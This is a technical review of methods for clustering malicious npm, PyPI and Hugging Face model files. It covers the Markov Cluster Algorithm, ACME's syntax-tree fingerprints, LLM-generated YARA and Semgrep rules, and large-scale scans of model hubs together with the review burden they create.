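The Markov Cluster Algorithm, introduced in *A Cluster Algorithm for Graphs* (van Dongen, 2000), also uses the number of links. It simulates random walks from sample to sample along the links. A walk that starts in a tightly linked family will probably stay there for a while, because most of the links lead to other members. Van Dongen compares this to driving around a city where only a few roads connect the districts.

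Van Dongen adds a link from each sample to itself, which avoids effects that depend on whether the number of steps is odd or even. C then has links to A, B, D and itself, so a walker at C takes each with probability 1/4. The algorithm stores the probability of each possible step in a matrix with one column for each starting point, then alternates two operations on the matrix.

Expansion calculates where the walker is likely to be after more steps. With an expansion setting of 2, the algorithm multiplies the matrix by itself to get the probabilities after two steps. A walker can get from C to D in two steps by staying at C and then moving to D, or by moving to D and then staying there. Each route has probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the total is 1/8.

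Inflation makes likely destinations more likely and unlikely ones less likely. The algorithm raises each probability to a power $r$ and then rescales each column so that it adds up to 1 again:

$$M'_{pq} = \frac{(M_{pq})^r}{\sum_i (M_{iq})^r}$$

Here $M_{pq}$ is the probability of going from sample $q$ to sample $p$. Setting $r = 2$ squares the probability of going from C to D, from 0.125 to about 0.0156. The squares in C's column add up to about 0.2135, so the new probability is 0.0156 / 0.2135, or about 0.073.

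The table follows a walker who starts at C. Each round consists of an expansion and an inflation, both set to 2, the value Ohm and colleagues used.

| Stage | A | B | C | D | E | F | D, E and F together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| After expansion | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.292 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.250 |
| After inflation | 0.246 | 0.246 | 0.398 | 0.073 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
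| After the second round | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.423 | 0.027 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.038 |
| After the third round | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.514 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The probability of ending up in the other family falls from 25% to 0.4% in three rounds and keeps shrinking towards zero. The algorithm stops when the matrix no longer changes. By then, a walker that starts at A, B or C always ends up at C, and one that starts at D, E or F always ends up at D, so the two families have separated. Without inflation, the walker would eventually be equally likely to be in either family, and Van Dongen notes that the algorithm would return only the connected components.

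The analyst doesn't have to specify the number of groups in advance, but a higher inflation setting generally produces more and smaller groups.

The algorithm is less suited to families that change gradually. If an attacker modifies a script a little with each upload, and each version resembles only the ones just before and after it, the links form a line. When van Dongen ran the algorithm on a line of seven points, it split the line in two, and the middle point belonged equally to both halves. Macropol, in *Clustering on Graphs*, also warns against using it for groups whose members are many links apart. An analyst could therefore mistake one long-running family for two.

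### How closely ACME matched the experts

Ohm and colleagues compared ACME's groups with groups that experts had made by hand. The experts' groups came from *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a set of malicious packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems that Ohm and others had published. The experts grouped packages if they had similar malicious code or if one package depended on another that contained the malicious code. Of the 174 packages in the original set, 157 belonged to one of 21 clusters.

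The experts were looking for campaigns, meaning sets of uploads by the same actor for the same purpose. Publication times sometimes supported their groupings. For example, the 36 packages in the largest cluster appeared in two bursts, 11 within 15 minutes and then 25 within half an hour about two weeks later. The collection left out 59 proof-of-concept packages by researchers. The sets of malicious model files include many such proofs of concept, so an analyst grouping them has a different mix of samples.

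ACME's test used only the npm packages. There were 114 at the time, 104 of which belonged to an expert cluster.

To score the result, Ohm and colleagues looked at every pair of packages. A true positive is a pair that both ACME and the experts put in the same group. A false positive is a pair that only ACME put together, and a false negative is a pair that only the experts put together. Precision, recall and their combination, the F1 score, are then:

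$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the example with six samples, each correct family contains three pairs, so there are six correct pairs. Merging all the samples gives 15 pairs, nine of them wrong, so recall is 1 but precision is 0.4. If a program instead left C on its own and grouped the other five correctly, it would find four of the six correct pairs and no wrong ones, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67.

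Ohm and colleagues tried five clustering methods on the same tree distances.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov Cluster Algorithm | 0.9747 | 0.9958 | 0.9851 |
| Connected components | 0.6761 | 0.9958 | 0.8054 |
| DBSCAN | 0.6761 | 0.9958 | 0.8054 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.6580 | 0.9967 | 0.7927 |
| Cliques | 0.9878 | 0.6074 | 0.7522 |

Connected components found almost all the correct pairs, but about a third of the pairs it joined were wrong. The Markov algorithm had the same recall and far higher precision, so it separated most of the wrongly merged packages.

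DBSCAN groups samples in regions where many lie close together, but Ohm and colleagues set it to form groups from just two packages at a distance of at most 1. With those settings it joins every such pair, just as connected components does. The two methods' identical scores suggest that the connected-components test also linked packages only at a distance of 1 or less. If so, even a strict definition of similarity didn't prevent chaining. HDBSCAN, a variant without a single fixed distance, merged slightly more.

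A clique is a group in which every member has a direct link to every other. This prevents chaining, which explains the high precision, but it splits families in which some versions differ too much to be linked directly. Cliques missed about 39% of the correct pairs.

The score of 0.9851 is high, but it mostly reflects a few large clusters. ACME found seven clusters, with 38, 36, 14, 3, 2, 2 and 2 packages. A cluster of 38 packages contains 703 pairs, while a cluster of two contains only one. The two largest clusters therefore account for 93% of the 1,430 pairs that ACME joined. The four smallest account for only six pairs, so ACME could get all four wrong and still score very well.

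Counting pairs also makes some errors look larger than they are. A precision of 0.9747 corresponds to about 36 wrong pairs, and a single package wrongly placed in the largest cluster would produce 37.

ACME's seven clusters cover 97 packages, so it left out at least seven of the 104 that the experts had grouped. Ohm and colleagues point out that the experts also used dependencies, which ACME ignores. Comparing code would not have connected two PyPI packages in the collection, for example. The first contained code to download a script that stole login keys. The second appeared almost a year later and had no malicious code of its own, but it depended on the first.

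Ohm and colleagues chose the Markov algorithm because it did best on these 114 packages, and they didn't repeat the comparison on a second labeled set. They also assumed that the experts' groups were complete and correct. ACME would probably do somewhat worse on new data, especially data with many small families.

### Later evidence from npm and PyPI

Larger collections also contain a lot of repeated code. *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses records of 23,425 malicious packages from ten software ecosystems, mainly npm and PyPI. Registries delete malicious packages, so the researchers had to look for surviving copies elsewhere and obtained files for only about 9,000.

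They connected packages that were exact duplicates, had similar code, depended on one another or appeared in the same security report. Similar code connected 6,320 packages, while dependencies connected only 28. This suggests that ACME loses little by ignoring dependencies, at least in registries.

Zhou and colleagues find similar code quite differently from ACME. They use an OpenAI model to turn each package's syntax tree into a list of about 3,000 numbers, then group the lists with K-Means. K-Means places a chosen number of centers among the samples, assigns each sample to its nearest center, moves each center to the middle of its samples, and repeats the last two steps. Zhou and colleagues start with three centers and add more until the centers stop changing.

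This method sorted 2,915 malicious PyPI packages from an earlier data set into only 25 groups, an average of 117 packages per group. So few groups would make writing signatures much easier if the packages in each one shared code. However, K-Means assigns every sample to a group, even a sample that resembles no other, so two packages in the same group may have much less in common than two packages that ACME links. The 25 groups are therefore good evidence of repetition but weaker evidence that each group shares code from which to build a signature.

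Zhou and colleagues also describe how the repetition arises. After a registry removes a malicious package, the attacker changes it slightly and uploads it again under a new name. Sejfia and Schäfer saw a similar pattern on npm, and they warn that their labeled data contains many clusters of similar samples from copycat campaigns, which may bias their results. A detector that recognizes one member of a large cluster will probably recognize the rest, so its score can depend heavily on a few families.

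Other researchers have grouped code in package registries. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025) cites a 2022 paper on detecting malicious packages through code reuse and a 2023 paper on finding malicious PyPI packages with code clustering. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites another paper that clusters the scripts packages run during installation.

### A shared payload on Hugging Face

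The best-documented case of code reuse in malicious model files involves two Hugging Face accounts, baller423 and star23. JFrog, a software company that scans new uploads to the hub, flagged a PyTorch model from baller423 that opened a reverse shell. According to JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, the same payload appeared in other models, including star23's "baller13", shortly after the first model disappeared from the hub. The two models' scripts differed only in the server address and port, and JFrog noted that the name "baller13" also resembled the deleted account's.

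Zhao and colleagues later made the same connection for another star23 model, "baller10", which MalHug had flagged. It was one of the ten models labeled "for research use" whose reverse shells pointed to several countries. All ten came from star23, so this account produced 11% of MalHug's 91 malicious models. Zhao and colleagues describe the case as a pattern of code reuse and adaptation, but they printed only the script from baller10 and didn't say how closely the other nine matched it.

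It is less clear who was behind the accounts. JFrog suspected researchers, because star23's model page carried a warning not to download the model and the server address in baller423's model belonged to a South Korean research network. Zhao and colleagues suggested that attackers might be using servers in different countries to hide their location. JFrog let the payload connect from a decoy computer to see what the operator would do, but the operator sent no commands before the connection ended a day later.

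The shared script is strong evidence that the two accounts' models are related, but it doesn't prove that one person ran both accounts. Star23 can't have copied baller13's script from JFrog's article, since the article already describes star23's model. But both accounts could have taken the script from a common source.

Analysts found these links by hand, by comparing scripts and noticing similar names. An exact hash of the payload would have missed the link between baller423's model and baller13, because the addresses differed. ACME's tree distance would probably have revealed it, because changing an address doesn't change the code's structure. The script in baller10 seems to have changed a little more. Its functions have shorter names in the version that Zhao and colleagues printed, although they may have condensed the code to fit the page. Shorter names wouldn't affect ACME's distance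 either.

JFrog's article also gives a real example of tests that could look like a campaign. JFrog says its own researchers uploaded a test model under the account name MustEr. Zhao and colleagues illustrate MalHug's extraction with `MustEr/gpt2-elite`, a model from the same account. Both models use the same Python module to run their code, so an analyst might reasonably group them. JFrog says that most of the supposedly malicious payloads on Hugging Face are attempts by researchers or people seeking bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws.

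### No published automatic grouping of model payloads

No one appears to have published a method for automatically clustering malicious model files by payload. MalHug extracts the scripts that such a method would need but does not group them. Zhao and colleagues' behavior categories are not families in ACME's sense, because two reverse shells can do the same thing without sharing code.

The closest published work is a pair of plots in SafePickle. Ohayon and colleagues represented each pickle by its opcode frequencies and plotted the files in two dimensions using t-SNE, which tries to keep similar files close together. Files from their own data set were widely spread, while those from PickleBall's set formed tighter clumps. They concluded that PickleBall's files are less varied.

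The plots don't identify families of malicious code, because Ohayon and colleagues didn't assign the files to groups or check whether neighboring files shared a payload. Most of the points aren't malicious files, and the clumps may exist largely because half of PickleBall's harmless models come from two libraries.

T-SNE can also distort the distances between groups and their apparent sizes, so comparing the spread of two separate plots is risky. Neighboring points may not share a payload, since unrelated payloads can have the same opcode frequencies.

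## Deriving signatures from a group

To search a hub for more samples like those in a group, an analyst needs a signature for that group. Ohm and colleagues generate signatures for npm packages automatically by hashing the functions in their code. Security analysts more often write text rules, and researchers have recently used language models to write them. Less is public about signatures for model files, and no one appears to have described generating them automatically.

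### How ACME computes a fingerprint

ACME computes one fingerprint for each function. It starts with the nodes at the bottom of the function's syntax tree, which have no children, and hashes the type of each one. It then works upwards. For every other node, it joins the node's type to the hashes of its children, from left to right, and hashes the result:

$$h(v) = \text{SHA-256}\big(\text{type}(v) \Vert h(c_1) \Vert h(c_2) \Vert \cdots\big)$$

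Here $v$ is a node, $h(v)$ is its hash, and $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are its children. $\Vert$ means joining end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard hashing algorithm. The hash of the top node depends on every node below it and serves as the function's fingerprint.

For example, the tree for `a+b` has a node for the operation and two names below it. ACME hashes the type "name" once for each name, then hashes the type "operation" together with those two results. It ignores the names themselves, the operator, and the values of any numbers or text. Ohm and colleagues point out that `a+b` and `a*b` therefore have the same fingerprint, while `a+(a+a)` and `(a+a)+a` have different ones.

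| Code | Structure that ACME hashes | Same fingerprint as `a+b`? |
|---|---|---|
| `a*b` | operation(name, name) | Yes |
| `a+1` | operation(name, literal) | No |
| `a+(a+a)` | operation(name, operation(name, name)) | No |
| `(a+a)+a` | operation(operation(name, name), name) | No |

Signatures are stricter than the clusters they come from because fingerprints must match exactly. ACME might still group two versions of a function that differ by one added line, even though their fingerprints differ completely. Ohm and colleagues suggest hashes that tolerate small changes could solve this problem.

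ACME partly makes up for this strictness by fingerprinting nested functions separately. It leaves the inner function out of the outer function's hash, and the inner function's own fingerprint stays the same if an attacker edits the outer one. This is probably how one signature later matched an npm package whose author had changed the connection code in a known reverse shell.

Fingerprints that ignore names are less reliable for very short code. Many malicious pickles make a single call with one piece of text. With the function's name and the text removed, a call that runs an operating-system command can have the same fingerprint as one that prints a greeting. ACME's fingerprints would suit longer scripts better, such as the nearly identical reverse shells that the accounts baller423 and star23 uploaded to Hugging Face.

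### Which fingerprints to keep

A malicious package usually contains plenty of harmless code, so most of its fingerprints are useless as signatures. ACME keeps a fingerprint only if it meets three conditions:

1. It occurs in no package from any other cluster.
2. It occurs in at least two packages of its own cluster.
3. It occurs in none of the 108 npm packages that other packages most often depend on.

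Ohm and colleagues wanted more than 108 popular packages, but technical problems with npm's website prevented this.

The first condition keeps the signatures of different clusters from overlapping. A new package with many functions could still match two clusters by containing one fingerprint from each, although Ohm and colleagues say the condition ensures that it matches only one.

Under the second condition, a sample with no known relatives gets no signature. Ohm and colleagues extracted fingerprints by hand for such packages, which gave them eight more signatures but only one more match on npm.

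Ohm and colleagues tested the signatures without the third condition to find out whether it was necessary. They split their 114 malicious packages into ten parts and tested each part against signatures built from the other nine. They also ran the signatures on the 108 popular packages. On average, the signatures matched 88% of the malicious packages, but the paper reports 46% false positives. If that is the share of popular packages that matched, the signatures flagged about 50 of the 108.

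The 88% may also be inflated. ACME had placed only 97 of the 114 packages, or 85%, in clusters. If the 88% covers all 114, some unclustered packages must have matched, most likely through harmless code.

Signatures that meet the third condition contain no code from the 108 packages, so they can't match those packages. A fair test of the condition would need other harmless packages. The condition removed only 12% of the fingerprints, but removing them roughly halved the number of matches when Ohm and colleagues scanned npm.

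### Good and bad signatures

The signatures varied enormously in size. The table gives the number of fingerprints at each stage.

| Cluster | Packages | Conditions 1 and 2 | All three conditions | After manual pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 3,752 | 3,282 | 3,232 |
| 2 | 36 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 40 | 34 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 75 | 72 | 22 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
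| Total | 97 | 3,875 | 3,396 | 3,263 |

Clusters 1 and 2 have almost the same number of packages, but cluster 1 produced 3,282 fingerprints and cluster 2 produced one. Cluster 2's fingerprint was a much better signature. It matched one package on npm, which was malicious, while cluster 1's fingerprints accounted for nearly all the matches in the scan and led to no confirmed malware. Ohm and colleagues conclude that ACME failed to pick out the distinctive code in cluster 1. The packages in that cluster probably share a lot of ordinary code that is absent from the 108 popular packages.

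One matching fingerprint is enough to flag a package, so a single harmless function among 3,282 can cause many false matches, even if the rest are distinctive.

Ohm and colleagues then pruned the signatures by hand. For each cluster, they looked at the 50 fingerprints with the most matches on npm and removed those that represented harmless code. This took about ten minutes per cluster. They removed only 133 fingerprints (3.9%), but this again cut the number of matches by about half.

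The table suggests that they stopped too early in clusters 1 and 5. Those signatures shrank by exactly 50 fingerprints, so every fingerprint they inspected was bad, and many of the remaining ones probably are too. At the same speed, checking the other 3,232 fingerprints in cluster 1 would take nearly 11 hours. Ten minutes was plenty for the other clusters. Cluster 3's signature went from 34 fingerprints to two and no longer matched anything on npm.

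This kind of pruning depends on a trial scan, because the analyst needs to know which fingerprints match most often. The same would be true on a model hub.

### YARA and Semgrep rules

Most signatures that analysts share are text rules, which people can read and edit. A YARA rule has a name, notes such as the author and purpose, strings, and a condition. The condition can require several strings before a file counts as a match, which ACME's matching rule doesn't allow.

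Semgrep searches source code by structure, using rules that look like code with placeholders. One published pattern, `$CLIENT.torrents_info(torrent_hashes=$HASH)`, finds calls that retrieve information about a file-sharing program's downloads. The placeholders `$CLIENT` and `$HASH` can stand for anything, so the pattern still matches if a variable is renamed, but the function must be called `torrents_info`.

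The three kinds of signature therefore fail under different changes to the code. Renaming can defeat a YARA rule if the rule requires a string that contains the old name. A Semgrep rule still matches when variable names change, but not when the attacker substitutes a different function. An ACME fingerprint still matches after either change, but fails if the attacker adds a statement to the function, which might not affect a YARA or Semgrep rule.

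YARA also works on any file, including a model, while Semgrep needs source code. To use Semgrep on a pickle, an analyst would first have to extract the payload or decompile the whole pickle into Python.

### Rules written by a language model

The Semgrep example comes from Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model*. They surveyed 7,415 existing rules, of which only 380 concerned open-source packages (46 of 4,574 YARA rules and 334 of 2,841 Semgrep rules). Most of the others dealt with email, cloud services, mobile apps and similar targets. Their tool, RuleLLM, uses a language model to write new rules from malicious packages.

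To group similar code, RuleLLM converts it into vectors with CodeBERT, a model trained on source code, and clusters the vectors with K-Means. It discards any group whose members aren't similar enough, then splits the code into blocks, such as single functions, that are short enough for the language model to read.

The model writes the rules in three stages:

1. **Crafting.** The model reads several similar blocks from one group and looks for suspicious features, such as network connections, file operations, encryption or attempts to gain privileges. It writes an analysis and a draft rule. Seeing several blocks at once should keep it from relying on details that occur in only one of them.
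2. **Refining.** The model compares the draft rules with its analysis, corrects them and merges those that overlap.
3. **Aligning.** A program tries to compile each rule. If this fails, the model gets the error message and tries to repair the rule, up to five times.

RuleLLM also checks package metadata for signs such as an empty description, a version number of 0.0 or a name that resembles a popular package's.

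Zhang and colleagues took 3,200 malicious Python packages from GuardDog, a public collection, and removed duplicates, which left 1,633. From these, RuleLLM generated 452 YARA rules and 311 Semgrep rules. Tested on the same 1,633 packages and 500 popular legitimate ones, the rules had a precision of 85.2% and a recall of 91.8%. The existing YARA rules, few of which concern packages, had a precision of 35.0% and a recall of 23.4%.

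The third stage seems to matter most. The language model alone reached 62.9% precision and 56.8% recall. Letting it repair rules that didn't compile raised these to 79.2% and 84.3%, and the other steps added smaller gains. The best results came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the same design would probably do better with a current model.

The reported scores make the rules look much better than they would be in practice. A recall of 91.8% means that the rules caught about 1,499 malicious packages. For precision to be 85.2%, they must also have flagged about 260 of the 500 legitimate packages, or 52%, which is consistent with the reported accuracy of 81.4%. Precision was high only because more than three-quarters of the test packages were malicious. Flagging every package would have given an F1 score of 86.7%, only 1.7 points below RuleLLM's 88.4%.

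On a real registry, almost every package is harmless. If one package in a thousand were malicious and the rules had the same error rates as in the test, more than 99% of the packages they flagged would be harmless.

Many of the rules were much more precise than the full set. Zhang and colleagues report a precision of about 98% for 278 of the YARA rules and about 97% for 158 of the Semgrep rules. An analyst could keep only these rules, much as Ohm and colleagues pruned their fingerprints, but would lose some recall.

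Sixty-five YARA rules and 62 Semgrep rules matched no malicious packages, even though the model had written them from malicious packages. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the failed Semgrep rules described the code too specifically. Each of ACME's fingerprints, by contrast, is certain to match at least two known samples, because it comes directly from them.

Zhang and colleagues don't describe a separate test set for the main result, so the rules were probably tested on the same packages that the model had read. A second experiment is more informative about new variants. RuleLLM wrote YARA rules from two packages in each group, and these rules detected 90.3% of the other packages. The average detection rate across groups was higher, at 96.6%, so the rules probably did worse in larger groups. This is good evidence that two packages are often enough to produce rules that detect the rest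 of their group, at least in a collection with so much repetition.

Not all of this success comes from shared code. One of the broadest rules, which looks for fake version numbers, matched 568 malicious packages by itself. Such a rule can be useful on a package registry, but it checks metadata that people enter, so its success is little evidence that a similar method would work on the code in model files.

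### The upkeep of public YARA rules

An analyst could download rules instead of writing them. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) collected 8.4 million YARA rules from 1,853 GitHub repositories. Grouping near-identical rules left about 94,400 distinct ones, with an average of about 89 copies each. Ten authors accounted for 80% of all adoption.

People copy these rules from one repository to another, and later corrections to the original don't reach the copies. Half of the repositories had received no update for at least 782 days. The median delay between a rule's first publication and its adoption elsewhere was 4.2 years, so a recently created collection can consist largely of old rules. The delay doesn't directly measure quality, because a rule copied after ten years may still work.

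Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues also tested the 14,595 rules that at least three repositories had adopted. The rules averaged 99.45 out of 100 on an automatic checker that looks for problems such as missing notes, inefficient patterns and conditions that can never be true. But on real files, many rules never matched anything, and others matched large numbers of harmless programs. One widely copied rule, which looks for Base64-encoded text, produced 1,337 false positives and was very slow.

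Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues criticize research on automatic rule generation for often treating a valid rule as a successful one. This is a little unfair to RuleLLM, since Zhang and colleagues measured its precision and recall. But RuleLLM flagged enough legitimate packages to support the broader point that generated rules need testing on a realistic mix of files.

The test files were mostly Windows programs and conventional malware, so the error rates don't carry over to model hubs. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) provides more relevant evidence. Some model repositories include separate Python files that run when a user loads the model and agrees to trust its code. Siddiq and colleagues scanned these files on five model hubs with public YARA rules. Only 25 of their 70 rule sources had rules that would compile, which they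 attribute to the others being out of date.

The 7,657 working rules matched something in 2,562 of the 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with such code, or 7%. But 83% of the matches came from one rule meant to recognize a 3D graphics format. The next most often matched rules were meant to detect signs of virtual machines. Siddiq and colleagues concluded that most of the matches were not evidence of malware. General-purpose rules therefore seem a poor substitute for rules based on malicious models, although this experiment didn't cover code inside the model files.

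### Signatures for model files

Researchers and security companies have written a few signatures specifically for model files. The earliest published set seems to be the YARA rules for "malicious/suspicious pickle files" that accompanied *Pickle Files* (2022), by the AI security company HiddenLayer. HiddenLayer analyzed three malicious pickles that had appeared in public repositories that year and noted that all three used very similar code to load an attack program into memory.

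The rules appear to be handwritten. The word "suspicious" suggests that some of them describe what a pickle can do, not only the code in those three samples. The samples are a small, early example of code reuse in malicious pickles. HiddenLayer doubted that they were part of legitimate research or security testing, which sets them apart from many later finds.

MalHug uses YARA rules more narrowly, to support its data-flow analysis, which traces information through a script from a source to a sink. This analysis works well when the source and sink are both Python functions that Zhao and colleagues can list in advance. When MalHug checks for remote control, however, the source is the text of a reverse-shell command, so it searches for that text with YARA rules. It also uses the rules to search for patterns typical of disguised code.

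Zhao and colleagues call the rules "custom" and don't mention generating them automatically, so they probably wrote them by hand. They say that no good collection of malicious models existed to test against, so the rules are more likely to reflect general knowledge of attacks than code shared by a group of known models. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many of the 91 malicious models the rules helped to find, so it's hard to judge how much the rules add to the data-flow analysis.

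ClamAV's signatures are by far the most widely used. ClamAV is a free antivirus program from Cisco, and Hugging Face has scanned uploads with it for several years. Cisco later announced new signatures, available to all ClamAV users, that detect malicious code in common model formats, including `.pt` and `.pkl` files. It also said it would scan every public file on Hugging Face.

Cisco announced ClamAV's ability to detect malicious pickles together with version 1.5, whose release notes describe its support for AI models only as file type recognition "for some kinds of AI model files". Snyder, the developer who wrote the change, called it preliminary in *Add CL_TYPE_AI_MODEL and associated file type magic signatures*. ClamAV now recognizes GGUF, ONNX and TensorFlow Lite files, while Snyder lists pickle and PyTorch as formats to consider later. ClamAV treats the files it recognizes as ordinary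 binary data, without reading their structure. The detection of malicious pickles must therefore come from the signatures, which, according to Cisco, also work with older versions.

Cisco doesn't explain how it writes these signatures or whether it derives them from groups of related samples. It says they detect "deserialization risks", which sounds more like a denylist of dangerous functions than a record of particular payloads. Ohayon and colleagues tested four existing scanning tools, including ClamAV, and found F1 scores between 7% and 63%.

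## Scanning whole repositories and reviewing the matches

Once analysts have signatures, they can search a whole registry or hub for matching files. This takes only a few days, even on a very large registry. Reviewing the matches is harder. Almost every file on these sites is harmless, so even a low error rate produces thousands of false alarms.

### ACME's scan of npm

On September 25, 2020, Ohm and colleagues downloaded the latest version of 1,396,413 of the 1,396,447 packages listed on npm. These contained about 20 million files and 750 million functions. The whole experiment took around 48 hours on ordinary hardware.

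Without the filter for harmless code, the signatures produced 283,887 matches, equivalent to one in five packages on npm. Removing the fingerprints that also occurred in popular packages cut this to 136,157, and pruning by hand cut it to 70,432. At one minute per match, reviewing the remaining matches would take one person about 29 weeks of full-time work.

Nearly all of them came from one cluster.

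| Cluster | Final matches | Notable packages among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70,228 | None reported |
| 2 | 1 | One that stole data |
| 4 | 3 | Three that opened reverse shells |
| 5 | 200 | Two proofs of concept |
| 3, 6 and 7 | 0 | None |

Cluster 1 accounted for 70,228 matches, or 99.71% of the total. Ohm and colleagues don't report how many of these packages they opened, but they can hardly have inspected them all by hand, so some may be malicious. The other clusters produced 204 matches, which would take about three and a half hours to review at a minute each. All four matches from clusters 2 and 4 were malicious, while none of the 200 from cluster 5 led to a confirmed attack.

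The paper's abstract gives a total of six malicious packages, all reported to npm and removed, but the body confirms only four. Of the six packages that Ohm and colleagues reported, one was a proof of concept, which npm removed without publishing a security advisory. Another, found with a handwritten signature, was not malicious itself but contained a copy of a known malicious package. npm informed its developer and left the package up. Ohm and colleagues also found a seventh package but didn't report it because it was a proof of concept by npm's head of security.

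The three malicious packages from cluster 4 had been on npm for more than two years. Their publication dates were close to those of the known samples, so Ohm and colleagues concluded that these packages were left over from an earlier attack. The package from cluster 2 was only 12 days old when they downloaded it, and much newer than most of its cluster. The same signatures can therefore find both old malicious packages that were never removed and newer ones that reuse their code.

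### Scans of model hubs

No one appears to have scanned a model hub with signatures generated from clusters. The large published scans used other detectors, but they give some idea of how many malicious models a scan might find.

For MalHug's scan, Zhao and colleagues listed 760,999 Hugging Face models in July 2024 and excluded those with restricted access. Of the remaining 705,991, 133,058 were empty repositories. MalHug found 91 malicious models, about one in 6,300 non-empty repositories.

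MalHug's first filter found 3,960 risky functions, layers and operations in models. All but 185 were uses of `getattr`, and none of those uses was malicious. A small team could check the other 185 by hand. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many of MalHug's final alerts were false, so its precision is unknown.

Ali and Case ran ModelShield, which watches what each model does when it runs, on models uploaded to three hubs between March 25 and May 5, 2026. They continued on Hugging Face alone until August 19.

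| Scan | Models | Malicious | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug on Hugging Face, 2024 | 705,991 | 91 | 1.3 |
| ModelShield on Hugging Face, March to May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 3.9 |
| ModelShield on Hugging Face, until August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 4.7 |
| ModelShield on ModelScope, March to May 2026 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelShield on Kaggle, March to May 2026 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The higher rates in 2026 don't show that Hugging Face has become more dangerous. ModelShield scanned only recent uploads, whereas MalHug scanned everything still online, after the hub and uploaders had time to remove some malicious files. The two studies also define "malicious" differently, and most of the 41 models look like tests.

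Test uploads may also explain why ModelShield found nothing on the other two hubs. If malicious models were as common there as on Hugging Face, it would have found about 12 on ModelScope and four on Kaggle. But many of the 41 repository names mention a scanner, and people who want to test a hub's scanner have little reason to upload to a hub without one. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented scanning on ModelScope as of October 2025.

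Siddiq and colleagues also ran public YARA rules on repositories with custom Python code on five hubs. They first traced which files could run when a user loads a model, which narrowed the set from 128,487 Python files to 67,009.

| Hub | Repositories with custom code | Repositories with a YARA match |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2,562 |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 24 |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 200 |
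| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 3 |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 12 |

They did not consider the matches clear evidence of malware on any of the hubs. As in the npm scan, one bad signature produced most of the matches. That signature, the 3D graphics rule, accounted for 86% of the matches on ModelScope and 61% on OpenCSG. Without it, the number of matches on Hugging Face would have fallen from about 30,000 to 5,200.

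Düzgün ran the largest and most recent scan, described in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026). It covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026, and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. That count almost certainly excludes malicious pickles, since Ali and Case had found far more malicious models in a much smaller number of uploads a few months earlier.

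### The review burden

Ali and Case provide the best figures on false alarms. They ran four static scanners, which inspect files without executing them, on 10,000 models. The scanners flagged 565 models, of which only eight (1.4%) were malicious. The other 557 used functions on the scanners' denylists for harmless purposes.

A reviewer would therefore have to check about 71 flagged models to find one malicious model. At five minutes per check, that would take about six hours. At the same flag rate, the 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face would produce about 185,000 flags. This estimate is rough because older models on the hub use pickle more often than new uploads do.

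ACME's results were not much better, even without cluster 1, since the remaining signatures produced 51 matches for every confirmed malicious package. But an analyst could review cluster 5 separately or drop its signature, leaving four matches, all malicious. A denylist is harder to divide this way because a function such as `getattr` is dangerous in a few models and harmless in thousands.

Some scanners try to reduce the number of matches that need review by examining the code they find. JFrog claims its scanner removes 96% of the false positives on Hugging Face. If it did equally well on Ali and Case's 557 false alarms, about 22 would remain, and a reviewer would need to check only about 30 models to find the eight malicious ones. But the 96% figure is JFrog's own and comes from a different set of flagged models.

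Language models can also do some of the reviewing. Ali and Case gave GPT-5.5 the recorded behavior of 10,000 models that ModelShield had judged harmless. GPT-5.5 found one model with a hidden command, which they confirmed by hand before adding a pattern for that behavior to ModelShield's list. But it also confidently labeled a harmless model malicious, so a person still had to check its findings. Newer language models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

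In all of these studies, the researchers who ran the scan also reviewed the results. The site then decides what to remove. For example, npm removed one proof of concept and left another package online.

### How Hugging Face scans uploads

Hugging Face runs every file through the antivirus program ClamAV at each commit, which is a saved change to a repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. It also runs its own import scanner on each pickle. Several outside companies scan the files as well:

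- **Cisco** provides the updated version of ClamAV and scans every public file.
- **Protect AI** scans public repositories with its Guardian scanner. By April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*.
- **JFrog** extracts code from model files and analyzes it for malicious use, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*.
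- **VirusTotal**, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, has supplied results since October 2025.

A repository's page shows a badge beside each file that has passed or failed the antivirus scan. Pickle files also have a list of imports, with suspicious ones highlighted. The page shows results from the partner scanners, and VirusTotal (2025) says its results link to a full public report. If any scanned file is unsafe, a message warns visitors to the repository.

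A missing badge can mean that the file is waiting for a scan, that the scan is in progress, or that the scan failed. Scans can take a few minutes, so a user can't tell whether the scanner couldn't read a file or someone has just uploaded it.

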